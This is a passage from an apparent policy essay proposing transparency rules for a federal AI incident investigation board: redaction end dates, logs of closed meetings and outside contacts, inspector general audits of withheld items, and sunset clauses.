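The board should also report how many redaction requests it refused, because an investigation in which it granted six of a company's 80 requests is different from one in which it granted six out of six.

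Each redaction needs its own end date because the reasons for redacting expire at different rates. A repaired flaw is safe to describe within weeks, and Google's Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix to publish details. Training methods lose commercial value as companies replace their models, so two years may be long enough. To extend a redaction, the board should have to vote again and publish its reason. A company that objects to a release could have 14 days to go to court, and the board would publish everything else in the meantime so that one disputed paragraph doesn't hold up the whole report.

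The board should publish the date, length and attendance of each closed meeting, the legal ground for closing it and the incident it concerned. The number of meetings alone would be a poor measure, since a nine-hour closed session could count as one meeting. The board should also publish the number of written votes, because members can vote in writing to avoid the meeting rules. These counts would help researchers measure displacement, since agencies no longer report figures on their meetings to Congress.

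Closed deliberation also makes outside pressure harder to see. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body whose funders could not read a judgment before publication unless it concerned them. A federal board could adopt a similar rule for the White House and members of Congress, and publish a list of every contact outsiders had with its members about an open case. These measures are especially important for board members whom a president can dismiss.

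Someone independent has to check the board's figures and reasons. An inspector general, the internal watchdog that many US agencies have, could read a random sample of the withheld items each year and publish how many the board should have released. The body in *Who Can Say No?* would also have to dissolve itself, and say so publicly, if no AI laboratory or investment fund had taken part after two years. Congress could similarly let the exception for closed meetings expire after five years unless it votes to renew it. Members could consult the log and the inspector general's findings before voting.

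Most redactions should lapse automatically if the board misses a deadline, so that delays don't prolong secrecy. Redactions of security flaws and patients' details should not, because an overworked office could release something dangerous by forgetting a date. If the board misses a deadline for those, the case could instead go to the inspector general, who would have 30 days to recommend release or a new date and would publish the recommendation.
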